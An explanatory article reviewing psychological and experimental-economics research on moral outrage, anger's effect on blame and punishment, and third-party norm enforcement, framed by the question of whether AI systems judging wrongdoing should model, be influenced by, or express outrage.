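# Should AI Systems Model or Express Moral Outrage When Judging Wrongdoing?

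## What is moral outrage, and what does it mean for an AI to model or express it?

Moral outrage is anger, on behalf of other people or a shared norm, at something a person takes to be wrong. It usually comes with a wish to see the wrongdoer condemned or punished. Someone who gets angry when they read that a landlord in another city has cheated tenants, and who wants the landlord fined, is morally outraged, even though the reader lost nothing. Psychologists study the emotion partly because it moves people to enforce norms when they could have ignored the violation, and partly because it makes them quick to blame and prone to punish more harshly than the offence warrants. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether anger is ever the right response to a wrong.

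That old argument now also applies to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn to write from enormous amounts of text. People bring them grievances and ask for a verdict. In a hypothetical case, a café manager has kept part of the staff's tips for a year. An employee finds out and, furious, asks an AI how bad this is and what should happen to the manager. It is not obvious how, if at all, the AI should respond to that fury, or whether it should express any itself.

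### Anger, outrage, disgust and contempt

Batson, Kennedy and colleagues (2007), in *Anger at unfairness*, used the term moral outrage only for anger at the violation of a moral standard. They distinguished it from personal anger, which people feel when someone harms them, and empathic anger, which they feel when someone harms a person they care about. The café employee may well feel all three: personal anger over the missing money, empathic anger for a coworker who fell behind on the rent that year, and moral outrage that a manager would take what customers meant for the staff.

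According to *Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?* (2010), no measurement seems able to tell moral outrage from personal anger, and much of the evidence for outrage confuses the two. To separate them, the experimenters varied whether the person excluded from something was the participant or a stranger, and whether the exclusion was fair. Anger that rises with unfairness even when a stranger is excluded may be outrage, while anger that rises only when the participant is excluded looks personal. The employee could be tested in roughly the same way, by asking whether they would be angry if the same thing happened at the café across the road.

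Researchers disagree about how much harm it takes to provoke outrage. In the experiments of *What elicits third-party anger?*, participants read newspaper articles that differed in whether someone had violated a moral norm and in how badly other people fared as a result. Anger depended heavily on the violation, while the outcome affected compassion but had little or no effect on anger. *Moral outrage drives the interaction of harm and culpable intent* (2022) reports that outrage, unlike anger, contempt or disgust, arose from the combination of culpable intent and severe harm, and that only the expression of outrage linked this combination to the punishments people chose. The findings may be compatible, because the earlier experiments were about anger, whereas the later work treated anger and outrage as separate responses. But they suggest that "outrage" in ordinary use means more than anger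 about a moral wrong. People might be angry at a manager who deliberately skimmed a few coins, but they would be more likely to feel outrage at one who knowingly underpaid the staff every month.

Disgust and contempt are also ways of condemning other people, and Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, groups them with anger. They differ mostly in what they move people to do. Anger motivates people to attack the wrongdoer, get back at them or set the injustice right. Disgust makes people want to avoid or expel the wrongdoer. Contempt is cooler, and involves looking down on someone and then treating them with less warmth and respect. An angry employee confronts the manager and demands the money, a disgusted one may resign, and a contemptuous one keeps working there but stops taking the manager seriously. Haidt considers anger the most typical moral emotion of the three, at least in Western cultures,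 because only anger motivates direct action to make violators change their behavior.

In *The CAD Triad Hypothesis*, Rozin, Lowery and colleagues (1999) proposed that each emotion responds to a different kind of violation, with anger responding to violations of individual rights, contempt to failures of duty or respect within a community, and disgust to violations of purity. They asked American and Japanese students to match descriptions of violations with facial expressions or emotion words, and the matches generally fit the hypothesis. Later findings fit it less well. *CAD or MAD?* (2014) used purity violations that involved no source of infection and found that people responded mainly with anger. The emotions can also work in combination. In *The Interactive Effect of Anger and Disgust on Moral Outrage and Judgments*, anger at sexual assault and at the picketing of funerals predicted outrage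 only in people who were also at least moderately disgusted. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* cites a study that measured "moral outrage" by asking about anger, contempt and disgust, and found statistically that participants did not distinguish among the three.

People don't clearly separate outrage from disgust when they report their emotions, so a study of "outrage" may have captured some disgust. The differences in behaviour are easier to defend. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* found that anger was associated with stronger punishment of every kind, whereas disgust was associated particularly with gossip about the offender.

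It also matters who is angry. The employee is a victim, while a regular customer who hears the story is a third party, someone the wrong did not harm. If that customer takes the trouble to complain to the owner, psychologists call the complaint third-party punishment. An AI that the employee consults is also a third party, since it has lost no tips.

A victim's or third party's anger can be integral, meaning that the case itself causes it, or incidental, meaning that it is left over from something unrelated. For example, the employee might open the tip ledger after spending the morning arguing with a phone company. The manager did not cause the anger left over from that argument, but it may still affect what the employee thinks the manager deserves. Psychologists who explain emotions through appraisals, or people's interpretations of events, expect that it will.

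### Wrongness, blame, punishment and proportionality

A full answer to the employee's two questions involves at least four judgments: that the act was wrong, that the manager is to blame for it, that the manager should be punished, and how severe the punishment should be.

A judgment of wrongness is about an act. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the field, argues that people use "morally wrong" to mark intentional violations of a moral norm. In a random sample of 100 uses of the phrase from a large body of American English, only one referred to arguably unintentional behaviour. "Bad" is a looser word. In an experiment Malle describes, people judged the theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected how bad they found the theft, but not how morally wrong they found it. An answer to "how bad is this?" may therefore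 depend on the person's relationship to the wrongdoer as well as on the act.

Blame is the judgment that a particular agent is responsible and at fault for a wrong. Judging blame takes more information than judging wrongness. In Malle's account, people first ask whether the agent caused the event and then whether they did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, people consider the agent's reasons, which may justify it or make it worse. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the agent could have prevented the outcome and had a duty to do so. For the café, this means finding out whether the manager caused the shortfall, whether they knew about it, and what the money was for, since replacing broken glasses and paying for a holiday are different reasons for taking tips. If the manager didn't know, it means asking whether a competent manager would have noticed and whose job it was to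 check.

Punishment is a burden imposed on a wrongdoer because of the wrong. Handing back the tips restores what the staff were owed, and a person can think that nothing more should happen. Dismissal, a fine or a criminal record adds a burden beyond repayment. Malle reports that recommendations of punishment depend on prior judgments of blame, but blame doesn't require a wish to punish, so the employee can blame the manager completely and want only the money and an apology.

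These judgments should be kept apart because they respond to different facts. In the experiments reported in *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008), people judged an act wrong chiefly to the extent that the agent wanted harm and believed it would follow. Blame and punishment depended much more on what actually happened. Suppose one manager tries to skim the tips but fails because a bookkeeper corrects the sums, while another misreads the payroll software and unknowingly keeps back several thousand pounds from staff. On Cushman's findings, people would call the first manager's conduct wrong but hesitate to say so of the second's. They would probably still assign the second manager some blame, and perhaps a penalty, because the staff lost money.

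Researchers debate why outcomes carry this weight. A review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, describes evidence that outcomes affect judgments in two ways. First, observers who learn of a worse outcome infer that the agent was more careless, and so blame the agent more. Second, they set stiffer penalties even when researchers control for how careless they think the agent was. The inference about carelessness could be reasonable, since serious losses sometimes mean that nobody was checking. The extra penalty is harder to justify, because two equally careless managers would get different punishments by luck.

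Not every study finds the judgments so distinct. Malle mentions one in which participants gave highly similar ratings of how wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy various violations were. Malle attributes this similarity to the study's format. Participants rated acts that had already been performed, and they used scales even for "forbidden", which people normally treat as a yes-or-no matter. That explanation is plausible, and a similar problem could arise with AI systems. If a model has to give a single number for "how bad" an act is, that number may reflect any of these judgments or a blend of them.

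Proportionality is the fit between the severity of a punishment and the gravity of the wrong. An advisor can correctly judge the manager's wrongdoing and blame, and be right that some punishment is due, but still make a serious mistake by recommending prison for taking a few hundred pounds, or a quiet word for a year of deliberate theft. Judging proportionality requires facts that a description of the act may leave out, such as how much money was involved and what has happened to other managers who did the same.

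### Modelling, being influenced, expressing

A language model gets its manner of judging from two stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict human writing, which includes court judgments, advice columns and many angry complaints. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as an ability to simulate many different characters. Post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to, by promoting some kinds of response and suppressing others. The developers do not control every trait of this character. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that even the people shaping the Assistant do not fully know who it is. A model has therefore had ample opportunity to learn how outraged people judge and talk, and an Assistant that speaks calmly may still judge as they do.

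When such a system answers the café employee, its answer could involve outrage in three ways, each of which can happen without the others. The system could model outrage by representing or predicting what people feel or would feel. It could let something like outrage influence its verdict. Or it could express outrage by using angry or indignant language in its own voice.

Suppose the AI replies that the other staff will probably be furious, more about the secrecy than the amount, and that someone neutral should chair a meeting about it. If it then recommends full repayment and a formal warning, as it would have if everyone at the café were calm, it is only modelling outrage.

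Now suppose the reply is calm and doesn't mention anyone's feelings, but recommends dismissal and a report to the police. If the employee had described the same facts in a drier message, the AI would have recommended repayment and a warning. The furious wording made the recommended punishment harsher, but nobody could tell this from the one reply. They would have to compare the replies to both messages, with the facts held constant.

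In a third version, the AI calls the manager's conduct disgraceful and says it makes its blood boil, but gives the same recommendation it would have given in neutral prose. It may also wrongly assume that the staff are outraged, when they have known for months and are resigned to it. In this case, the AI expresses outrage without correctly modelling anyone's and without letting outrage affect its verdict.

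Expression in this sense is narrower than condemnation. An AI can write that keeping the tips was a serious wrong and that the manager is fully to blame without expressing outrage. Influence also does not require that the system feel anything. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they call the resulting patterns of behaviour "functional emotions". *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that the model keeps the present speaker's emotion separate from the other party's. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), an otherwise critical assessment, notes that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues do not claim that the model feels these emotions.

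People disagree about whether an AI that judges wrongdoing should do any of these things, and accepting one of them settles little about the rest. Modelling is the easiest to defend, because an advisor who cannot foresee the staff's anger will give poor advice about how to handle it. But someone who wants the AI to foresee that anger can consistently deny that the anger should add a day to the manager's suspension, because what the manager deserves depends on what the manager did.

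Another person might think that outrage captures something about the gravity of a wrong that a list of facts misses, and so want it to count in the verdict. The same person could still want a calm reply, for fear that an indignant one would send an already furious employee straight into the manager's office. Someone else might want some indignation in the wording, because a flat reply can seem indifferent to a person whose employer has robbed them, but not want it to influence the recommendation. This last position is awkward because if the angry words have no connection with how the system reached its verdict, they are there for their effect on the employee, who may well think they mean more than that.

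## How does anger change judgments of blame?

Someone who is angry about a wrong usually also has grounds for blame, so their verdict alone doesn't show how much the anger contributed. To isolate the effect of anger, psychologists make people angry about one thing and ask them to judge another. If a café employee blames a manager more after an argument with a phone company, the extra blame cannot come from anything the manager did. Researchers have since adapted this test to language models. The best-known theory of how anger affects people's judgments is the appraisal-tendency framework of psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner.

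### The appraisal-tendency framework

Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, proposed predicting each emotion's effects on judgment from the appraisals that give rise to it. Most earlier theories sorted feelings by valence, meaning whether they are pleasant or unpleasant, which implies that anger, fear and sadness should all make people judge things gloomily. Lerner and Keltner objected that a very frightened leader would presumably make different decisions from an angry one.

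They based the appraisals on work by Smith and Ellsworth, who had asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate the events on certainty, pleasantness, attention, anticipated effort, control and responsibility. Certainty, control and responsibility distinguish anger from other negative emotions. An angry person feels sure about what happened, thinks that people rather than circumstances controlled it, and holds someone else responsible.

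The process would start with the employee's phone bill. The employee is certain that the phone company overcharged them, thinks somebody there could have prevented it, and considers it the company's fault. These appraisals produce anger, which directs the employee's attention to getting the wrong put right. The anger also inclines the employee to appraise the next event in the same way, which Lerner and Keltner call an appraisal tendency. When the employee sees a shortfall in the ledger, they are quicker to feel certain about what happened, to see somebody's decision behind it, and to hold the manager responsible. The possibility of a payroll software error comes to mind less easily. Anger would suggest answers to the first two questions in Malle's account of blame, about cause and intention, before the employee had looked into either.

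Fear and sadness should have different effects. A frightened person feels uncertain and thinks that circumstances are in control, while a sad person attributes bad events to circumstances. So an employee who spent the morning worrying about redundancy should be slower to conclude that the manager took the money, and one who spent it grieving should more readily think of a bad season or a muddled payroll system. When it comes to blame, shame is the opposite of anger, because ashamed people hold themselves responsible.

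Lerner and Keltner compared how anger and fear relate to judgments of risk. They asked 97 undergraduates how prone they were to each emotion, then had them estimate how many Americans die each year from causes such as strokes and floods. Students prone to fear gave higher estimates and those prone to anger gave lower ones, which a theory based on valence cannot easily explain. But the researchers measured the students' dispositions and did not make anyone angry or afraid, so the study couldn't establish that the emotions caused the difference. Both associations also only just reached statistical significance.

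Anger may also affect how carefully people think. Bodenhausen, in *Negative Affect and Social Perception*, reports that angry participants relied on stereotypes more than sad ones did, while sad participants judged much as people in a neutral mood did. Anger could therefore distort an employee's judgment in two ways, by making them certain too early that the manager did it and by making them rely on a stereotype of managers.

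### Anger carried into unrelated cases

The experiments in *Beyond Simple Pessimism* (Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards, 1993) inspired the framework. They compared angry and sad people's judgments about causes. In the first experiment, sad participants thought events with situational causes were more likely than angry participants did. In the second, participants explained an ambiguous event, and sad participants held the situation more responsible than angry participants did. Angry participants leaned towards human causes. The events were routine and hypothetical, such as missing a cab, and participants judged causation, which is only the first step in judging blame.

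*Sober Second Thought* (Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock, 1998) tested whether anger at one event affects how people judge responsibility for another. Participants watched a video clip that was either infuriating or emotionally neutral. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, they judged people whose carelessness had harmed someone. In one case, a parking attendant leaves a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill, and it rolls down and breaks several of a rider's bones. In another, a foreman with a good safety record notices a loose guard on a machine but keeps the line running until the end of the day, and a worker loses two fingers. Participants who had watched the infuriating clip were more punitive towards these defendants, even though the cases were unrelated to the clip.

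The same three researchers then asked what would stop the anger from carrying over. In *Rage and reason*, Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reasoned that people angry at a wrong want to see justice done, and that their anger should stop influencing other judgments once it has been done. They recruited 133 students and showed 106 of them a film scene in which a man beats up a helpless teenager. Beforehand, they told 27 of these viewers that the attacker had been appropriately punished, told 29 that he had escaped punishment on a technicality, and told the other 50 nothing about his fate. The remaining 27 students did not watch the scene. All the students then judged the four cases of carelessness.

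The three groups who watched the scene reported about the same level of anger, but it predicted later judgments in only one group. Among students who believed that the attacker had gone free, differences in anger accounted for 51% of the variation in how harshly they treated the careless defendants, compared with 3% or less in the other groups. Lerner and Keltner took this as evidence for a limit on appraisal tendencies: people can stay angry after justice has been done, but the anger no longer affects how they judge others. By this reasoning, a refund from the phone company would help the manager more than giving the employee an hour to calm down.

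The 51% comes from a correlation among 29 people. The experimenters decided at random what each student heard about the attacker, but not how angry each student became. The result could therefore arise because people who anger easily at an injustice are also harsher judges. Eight of the 29 did not get angry at the scene and were then lenient towards the defendants. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that they may have been unusually fair-minded people who trusted the legal system and looked for reasons to excuse the attacker. If so, their fair-mindedness explains both their calm and their leniency, and their lack of anger had little effect on their judgments.

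The harshness score averages ratings of intention, blame, recklessness, compensation and deserved punishment, so we can't tell from the score which of these judgments anger affected. The anger measure also included contempt, disgust and sadness, because films that make people angry tend to disgust them too.

Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether angry people stop caring about intentions. In every group that saw the scene, students recommended more punishment for defendants who seemed to have acted more intentionally. When the researchers controlled for anger, this link remained among students who thought the attacker had been punished and among those who did not know his fate. Among those who thought he had escaped punishment, the coefficient for intent fell from 0.43 to 0.26 and was no longer statistically significant. However, the coefficient for anger in the same analysis was 0.29,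 and a group of 29 students is too small to distinguish the two. The researchers' conclusion that unresolved anger makes people punish without regard to intent is therefore too strong.

The students may have been reasoning rather than just acting out of anger, since treating other offenders more harshly could make sense if attackers go free. Goldberg and colleagues reject this explanation because no participant saw a connection between the film and the later cases. But people can't always report what influenced them, and a belief that the courts are too soft could affect a person's judgments without their noticing.

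### How large and how reliable is the effect?

*On Being Angry and Punitive* (Ask and Pina, 2011) reports an experiment that avoids several of these problems. Ask and Pina randomly assigned 143 Swedish undergraduates to an angry, sad or neutral condition and compared the groups' averages. Students in the angry condition imagined working for an unfair employer who takes credit for their work, those in the sad condition imagined a grandfather's death, and those in the neutral condition imagined an ordinary day. They all then read about Jakob, the treasurer of a sports club, who withdrew money for renovations and failed to return the roughly $1,000 left over. Jakob said he had forgotten.

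Angry students rated Jakob's behaviour as more intentional than neutral students did (4.52 versus 3.87 on a seven-point scale). They also thought he had more control over what happened (6.23 versus 5.73) and wanted him punished more. The difference in perceived intent is about half a standard deviation, which is large enough to matter when the evidence is ambiguous. It is still small compared with the differences between individuals, since the emotion condition accounted for less than 5% of the variation in ratings of intent.

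Sad students did not differ reliably from neutral ones on any of these measures. Ask and Pina concluded that the effects came from anger in particular rather than from bad feeling in general. Their evidence supports this better for punishment than for intent, because the sad students' average rating of intent, 4.11, fell between those of the angry and neutral students and did not differ significantly from either. Contrary to what the appraisal-tendency framework would predict, sadness also did not make students attribute less control to Jakob, though the story gave them few circumstances to blame.

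Angry students in the experiment wanted more punishment largely because they saw more intent. This fits Lerner and Keltner's view that anger makes people quicker to see human agency. It also fits the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, which holds that people who react badly to an event want to blame someone, and then interpret the evidence to support that blame. The result doesn't show which theory is right. Under either theory, an angry judge may sincerely believe that the harsher verdict follows from the facts, because anger has already changed what the judge takes the facts to be.

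Ask and Pina also misdescribe the 1999 experiment. They write that anger predicted harshness both among students who thought the attacker had escaped punishment and among those who had heard nothing about his fate. In the original results, anger explained only 1% of the variation in harshness in that last group. This matters because people who hear of a wrong often never learn what happened to the wrongdoer.

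The most direct evidence against the effect comes from *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (Díaz, Viciana and Gomila, 2017), which examines a well-known puzzle about intention. In the standard story, the chairman of a company approves a programme for profit and says he doesn't care at all that it will also harm the environment. When the philosopher Joshua Knobe presented this story, 82% of people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and the chairman was just as indifferent, 77% said he did not help it intentionally. One explanation is that people get angry at the first chairman and their anger makes the harm look intended.

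Díaz and colleagues tested this explanation in three studies. In the first, people more prone to anger saw slightly less intention in the harm and did not assign significantly more blame. In the second, 238 people wrote about either a time when they were extremely angry or a trip to the grocery shop. Both groups judged the chairman's intentions and accountability almost identically. Many of them gave the highest possible rating for intention, which left no room for anger to raise it. The third study therefore used milder cases, such as a city planner who knows that a plan to cut pollution will increase unemployment and doesn't care. Ratings were no longer at the top of the scale, but the 215 participants still gave similar answers whether they had written about something infuriating, amusing or neutral. The differences in blame came closer to statistical significance than those in intention,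 but did not reach it.

These results are strong evidence that anger doesn't explain the chairman puzzle, but weaker evidence that anger never affects blame. In Díaz and colleagues' second study, the typical participant in the anger group reported an anger of only 1 on a scale from 0 to 8 when asked at the end of the survey how they felt. Ask and Pina's angry students averaged 5.30 on a similar scale, although they were rating how they had felt while imagining the unfair employer. They also had to guess whether Jakob meant to keep the money, whereas the chairman and the planner plainly knew what would happen and did not care. If anger works by filling gaps in the evidence, it should have less effect when there are fewer gaps.

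That is a plausible way to reconcile the findings, but none of these studies tested it by varying how ambiguous the case was. The third study was also larger than Ask and Pina's and made people measurably angrier, so it had a fair chance of detecting an effect of the size they reported. Díaz and colleagues considered the missing link between anger and blame perhaps their most surprising result, and called for researchers to reassess it.

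Preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses in advance, have so far tested the framework's predictions about risk, not blame. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* (Mayiwar and Björklund, 2021) reports three such studies with 1,483 participants in total. In the first, people prone to anger took more risks and people prone to fear took fewer, at least among those who rarely step back from their feelings. But in the third, where participants reflected on something in their current lives that angered or frightened them, the emotion had no overall effect on their choices. The framework therefore did better at describing differences between angry and fearful people than at predicting what happens when someone becomes angry. This is a reason not to treat the link between emotions and appraisals as settled, though it doesn't show that anger has no effect on blame.

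The evidence best supports the view that anger has a modest effect on blame, and that the effect depends on the circumstances. Anger may well lead someone to see more intent and more fault when they have an unresolved grievance and are judging an ambiguous act in private. The employee with the ledger is in this position. If the manager had left a note admitting to the theft, the employee's anger at the phone company would probably have made much less difference.

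### Accountability as a remedy

The 1998 experiment also tested accountability as a possible remedy. Lerner and colleagues led some participants to expect that they would have to justify their judgments to someone else, and left others anonymous. Accountability reduced the tendency of anger from the video to make people more punitive in the unrelated cases.

Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that accountable people pay attention to how they are reaching a judgment, notice that their current feeling has no bearing on it, and discount the feeling. If this is right, accountability can work on people who remain furious. A simpler remedy may be to name the feeling or trace it to its real source, since other research suggests that doing so weakens its influence. To avoid this effect, Ask and Pina, like Díaz and colleagues, waited until the end of their experiments to ask participants about their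 emotions. It might help the employee to say, before opening the ledger, that they are still angry about the phone bill.

Trying to shut anger out is a less promising strategy. In *The Joint Contribution of Activation and Inhibition in Moderating Carryover Effects*, Fiori and Shuman (2017) measured how well 85 students could direct their attention towards or away from angry faces and words. They then angered about half of the students with nearly unsolvable anagrams, loud Stravinsky and increasingly irritable messages telling them to speak up. Afterwards, all the students judged an ambiguous character called Donald. Among the angry students, both those who were better at ignoring angry cues and those who were quicker to pick them up judged Donald more negatively. Fiori and Shuman suggest that suppressing anger may tire people out or make the anger rebound. But the sample was small, and each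 pattern appeared only when the analysis included both abilities, so the study gives reason for caution about suppression but doesn't prove that it backfires.

Accountability also has limits. *Brutality Under Cover of Ambiguity* (Fincher and Tetlock, 2015) found that people imposed harsh physical punishments on extreme offenders when they could plausibly deny that retribution was their motive. Subtle reminders of accountability suppressed this, which suggests that some people knew how their choices would look and adjusted them. In a review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock ask whether it changes how people think or only what they say they think, and when it amplifies biases instead of reducing them. The audience probably matters. An employee who has to explain a verdict to a neutral accountant has a reason to recheck the figures, but if the audience is a room of furious coworkers,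 the employee may have a reason to judge more harshly than the figures justify.

### Anger about the case itself

Most of these experiments concern incidental anger, because it is plainly irrelevant to the case. Moral outrage is usually integral, like the employee's anger about the tips, and the findings on incidental anger don't necessarily apply to it. Integral anger can rest on good evidence, so an angry person who assigns more blame may be responding correctly to a worse act. Also, judging that someone else is responsible helps to produce anger, so a correlation between anger and blame may only show that people get angry at those they already blame.

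Small, Lerner and Fischhoff (2006), in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, came close to an experiment on integral anger. In November 2001, they randomly assigned a national sample of Americans to write about what made them most angry (312 people) or most sad (334 people) about the September 11 attacks. In the anger group, 73.1% mentioned at least one cause, compared with 33.3% in the sadness group, although both groups wrote about the same amount.

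Angry respondents named people as causes more often than sad ones did (58.0% to 29.0%), which fits the idea that anger makes people look for someone to blame. But they also named situations more often (31.1% to 10.6%), so anger did not turn them away from situational explanations. This does not match the pattern that Keltner and colleagues had found with incidental anger. Small and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the anger was integral (caused by the event being explained), or because a real and complex event gave people more to explain than a missed cab does.

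The writing question could also have produced much of the difference in causes, without anger changing anyone's view of who was responsible. The researchers counted causes in the same passages in which people had been asked to explain their anger or sadness, and people naturally name a culprit when explaining anger and describe a loss when explaining sadness. The two groups' reported anger differed only slightly, at 5.40 and 4.82 on a scale from 0 to 8. There was also no neutral group, so it is unclear whether anger increased the number of causes or sadness reduced it.

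In a simulated capital trial cited by Díaz and colleagues, making mock jurors angrier led them to give too little weight to mitigating circumstances. *The Interactive Effect of Anger and Disgust in Moral Outrage and Judgments* found that when people looked at photographs of a murder victim, anger made them more confident in a guilty verdict, through moral outrage, only if they were also at least moderately disgusted. Disgust had the same effect regardless of how angry they were. A gruesome photograph shows how badly the victim suffered but usually says little about who did it, so greater confidence in the defendant's guilt is hard to justify whichever emotion produced it.

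Anger that fits one part of a case can be out of place in another. The Jury Expert's *How Emotional Blunting May Influence Their Judgments in the Courtroom* (2011) discusses whether jurors angered by the prosecution's opening statement would feel as much sadness as other jurors when the defence presents something sad. Similarly, if the café employee is angry about the missing tips and then hears that the manager has also been paying the cleaner late, that anger is no evidence about whether the late payments were deliberate. It also does not help the employee to listen when the manager starts to explain.

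## Does outrage help to enforce norms?

Norms need people to enforce them, and defenders of outrage argue that few would bother if they never got angry. That would be a reason to value anger even if it leads people to see more intent and fault than the evidence supports. A regular customer who complains to the café's owner about the tips gives up part of an afternoon, risks a row with the manager and gets nothing in return. A calmer customer might agree that the manager behaved badly but go home without complaining. Economists have tested parts of this argument with games played for real money, which let them measure how much people will give up to punish someone who has wronged a stranger.

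### Paying to punish on a stranger's behalf

In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher studied what is now called the third-party punishment game, and *Outraged AI* (2025) uses a version of it to test language models. Player A starts with 100 points and may give up to 50 of them to player B, who starts with none and makes no decisions. Player C starts with 50 points and can spend them to punish A, who loses three points for each one C spends. The players are anonymous and play only once, so punishing A cannot earn C a reputation or better treatment later, and a player C who cared only about money would never do it.

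Sixty-six students in Zurich played the game, 22 in each role. Whenever A gave less than half, about 60% of the third parties punished, and they spent more the less A gave. If A gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average, which took 42 from A. A would still have finished with 58 points, compared with 50 for sharing equally, so selfishness remained profitable with a single third party. Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that this could be an artefact of having only one third party. Several customers complaining about the tips might have more effect than one.

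Victims punished unfair sharing more heavily than third parties did. In a further experiment with 92 students, player B could punish either the person who had shared with them or someone from another pair. For every 10 points by which a gift fell short of an equal split, victims spent about 4.5 points on punishment and third parties about 2. Victims punished heavily enough that unfair sharing was no longer profitable.

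Fehr and Fischbacher also tested whether third parties would enforce a norm of cooperation. Two players each chose whether to keep 10 points or pass them to the other, who would receive triple the amount. Of 24 observers, 11 punished a player who kept the points while the other passed theirs on. Only five punished when both players kept their points, and they spent much less on it. The observers apparently applied a norm of cooperating with people who cooperate, since they punished the same selfish choice more when the other player had cooperated.

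Fehr and Simon Gächter had already studied how punishment affects a group, in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002). Members of four-person groups received 20 units each and could contribute any amount to a common pool. The experimenters increased the pool and divided it equally among the members. The group earned most if everyone contributed, but each member earned most by contributing nothing. In some rounds, players could give up one unit to take three from another member. According to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary of the data, contributions rose from round to round when players could punish and fell when they could not.

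The groups changed after every round, so nobody met the same person twice. If A punished B for free-riding and B then behaved better, the benefit went to whoever B met next, not to A. Elster (2005) explains that this is why Fehr calls the punishment altruistic.

Punishers do not always target free riders, however. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran similar games with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. Paying to punish others therefore supports cooperation only if people punish free riders.

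### Do people punish like this outside the laboratory?

Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, distinguishes a narrow reading of these experiments, as measuring a psychological disposition under controlled conditions, from a wide reading, as also showing how people sustain cooperation in ordinary life. Guala thinks the narrow reading is defensible but finds no evidence that the small egalitarian societies studied by anthropologists rely on punishment that leaves the punisher worse off. Historical work suggests that communities typically use institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on those who punish. Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replies that field evidence is hard to interpret and that concern for others probably plays a role outside the lab too.

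Frank Marlowe and colleagues found more third-party punishment in large, complex societies than in small-scale ones. This is some evidence against the view that third-party punishment evolved to keep order in small bands, but it fits the idea that people who rarely meet again need such punishment to keep each other honest.

When people respond to wrongs in daily life, they don't always match the response to the severity of the offence. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) compared how bystanders on a train platform reacted to someone dropping a coffee cup and to someone dropping a paper bag full of rubbish. Passengers in a survey tended to think dropping the bag deserved a stronger reprimand, but bystanders punished the two violations at about the same rate.

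The diary study *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* covers 257 people's responses to 1,507 violations. They were more likely to confront an offender if they were the victim, had more power or valued the offender more. They were more likely to gossip if the violation was severe or they had less power. So a junior barista who finds out about the tips will probably tell the other staff before confronting the manager.

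These findings weaken the claim that norms depend on people making large sacrifices to punish wrongdoing. They are weaker evidence against the claim that norms depend on outrage, because outrage could also motivate responses that require smaller sacrifices.

### Is anger the motive?

Fehr and Gächter concluded that people punish free riders because of negative emotions towards them. Fehr and Fischbacher's participants also answered questions about how they would feel in various situations, and their answers matched the pattern of punishment. But Fehr and Fischbacher acknowledge that the match does not prove that emotions caused the punishment, and that people may misjudge what they would feel.

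Better evidence comes from measuring emotion during the game or changing it beforehand. Joffily, Masclet and colleagues (2013), in *Emotions, Sanctions and Cooperation*, recorded skin conductance, a sign of arousal, and asked participants how good or bad they felt. Cooperators reacted emotionally to free-riding and then punished it. Free riders felt bad about being punished and contributed more afterwards. Drouvelis and Grosskopf (2016) used short video clips to make participants angry or happy before a similar game, and the angry ones punished more than the others. This shows that anger can increase punishment, but because the clips caused the anger, it doesn't show that people who punish free riders are normally angry at them.

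Some researchers think a preference for fair outcomes explains the behaviour better. A reanalysis of the 2002 data suggested that participants were mainly trying to reduce inequality by punishing the highest earners. The same motive could explain why a third party with 50 points would punish someone who kept 100. But it cannot explain why five of Fehr and Fischbacher's observers punished pairs who had both kept their points, since the observers were already better off than those pairs. However, five is a small number, and two observers punished a player who had cooperated when the other player did not.

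In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) used the ultimatum game to compare two explanations for why people reject unfair offers: social preferences and anger. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. In a variant, the impunity game, the proposer keeps their share even after a rejection. Buskens and colleagues measured brain activity and facial expressions, and found that people rejected offers least when rejection would cost the proposer nothing. They concluded that this favours social preferences over anger. However, an angry person usually wants the wrongdoer to lose something, so they would also have little reason to reject an offer when the proposer keeps their share anyway. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* defends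 the opposing view using ultimatum games with anonymity.

Emotions other than anger are also involved in punishment. *The Impact of Emotions and Empathy-Related Traits on Punishment Behavior* (Klimecki, Vuilleumier and Sander, 2016), a study of 40 men, found that those who felt more malicious joy punished an unfair partner more. Anger is probably a common motive for costly punishment, but a dislike of inequality or the pleasure of getting even can also motivate it.

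### Why would a feeling help?

Punishment by individuals creates a problem that Guala calls a second-order dilemma. Every member of a group benefits when someone punishes a free rider, but only the punisher bears the burden, so each person would like somebody else to do it. If all the café's customers reason this way, nobody complains and the manager keeps the tips.

One proposed solution, which Guala traces to the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer, is that emotions bypass the calculation. An angry customer complains without working out whether it is worth the trouble. If the manager knows that some customers are like this, skimming becomes risky even though no customer would gain from complaining. Anger thus works as a commitment because it makes credible a threat that a purely self-interested person would have no reason to carry out. It may also make people respond before they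 can talk themselves out of it. Being the target of anger is unpleasant, so an angry response can deter people even without a fine.

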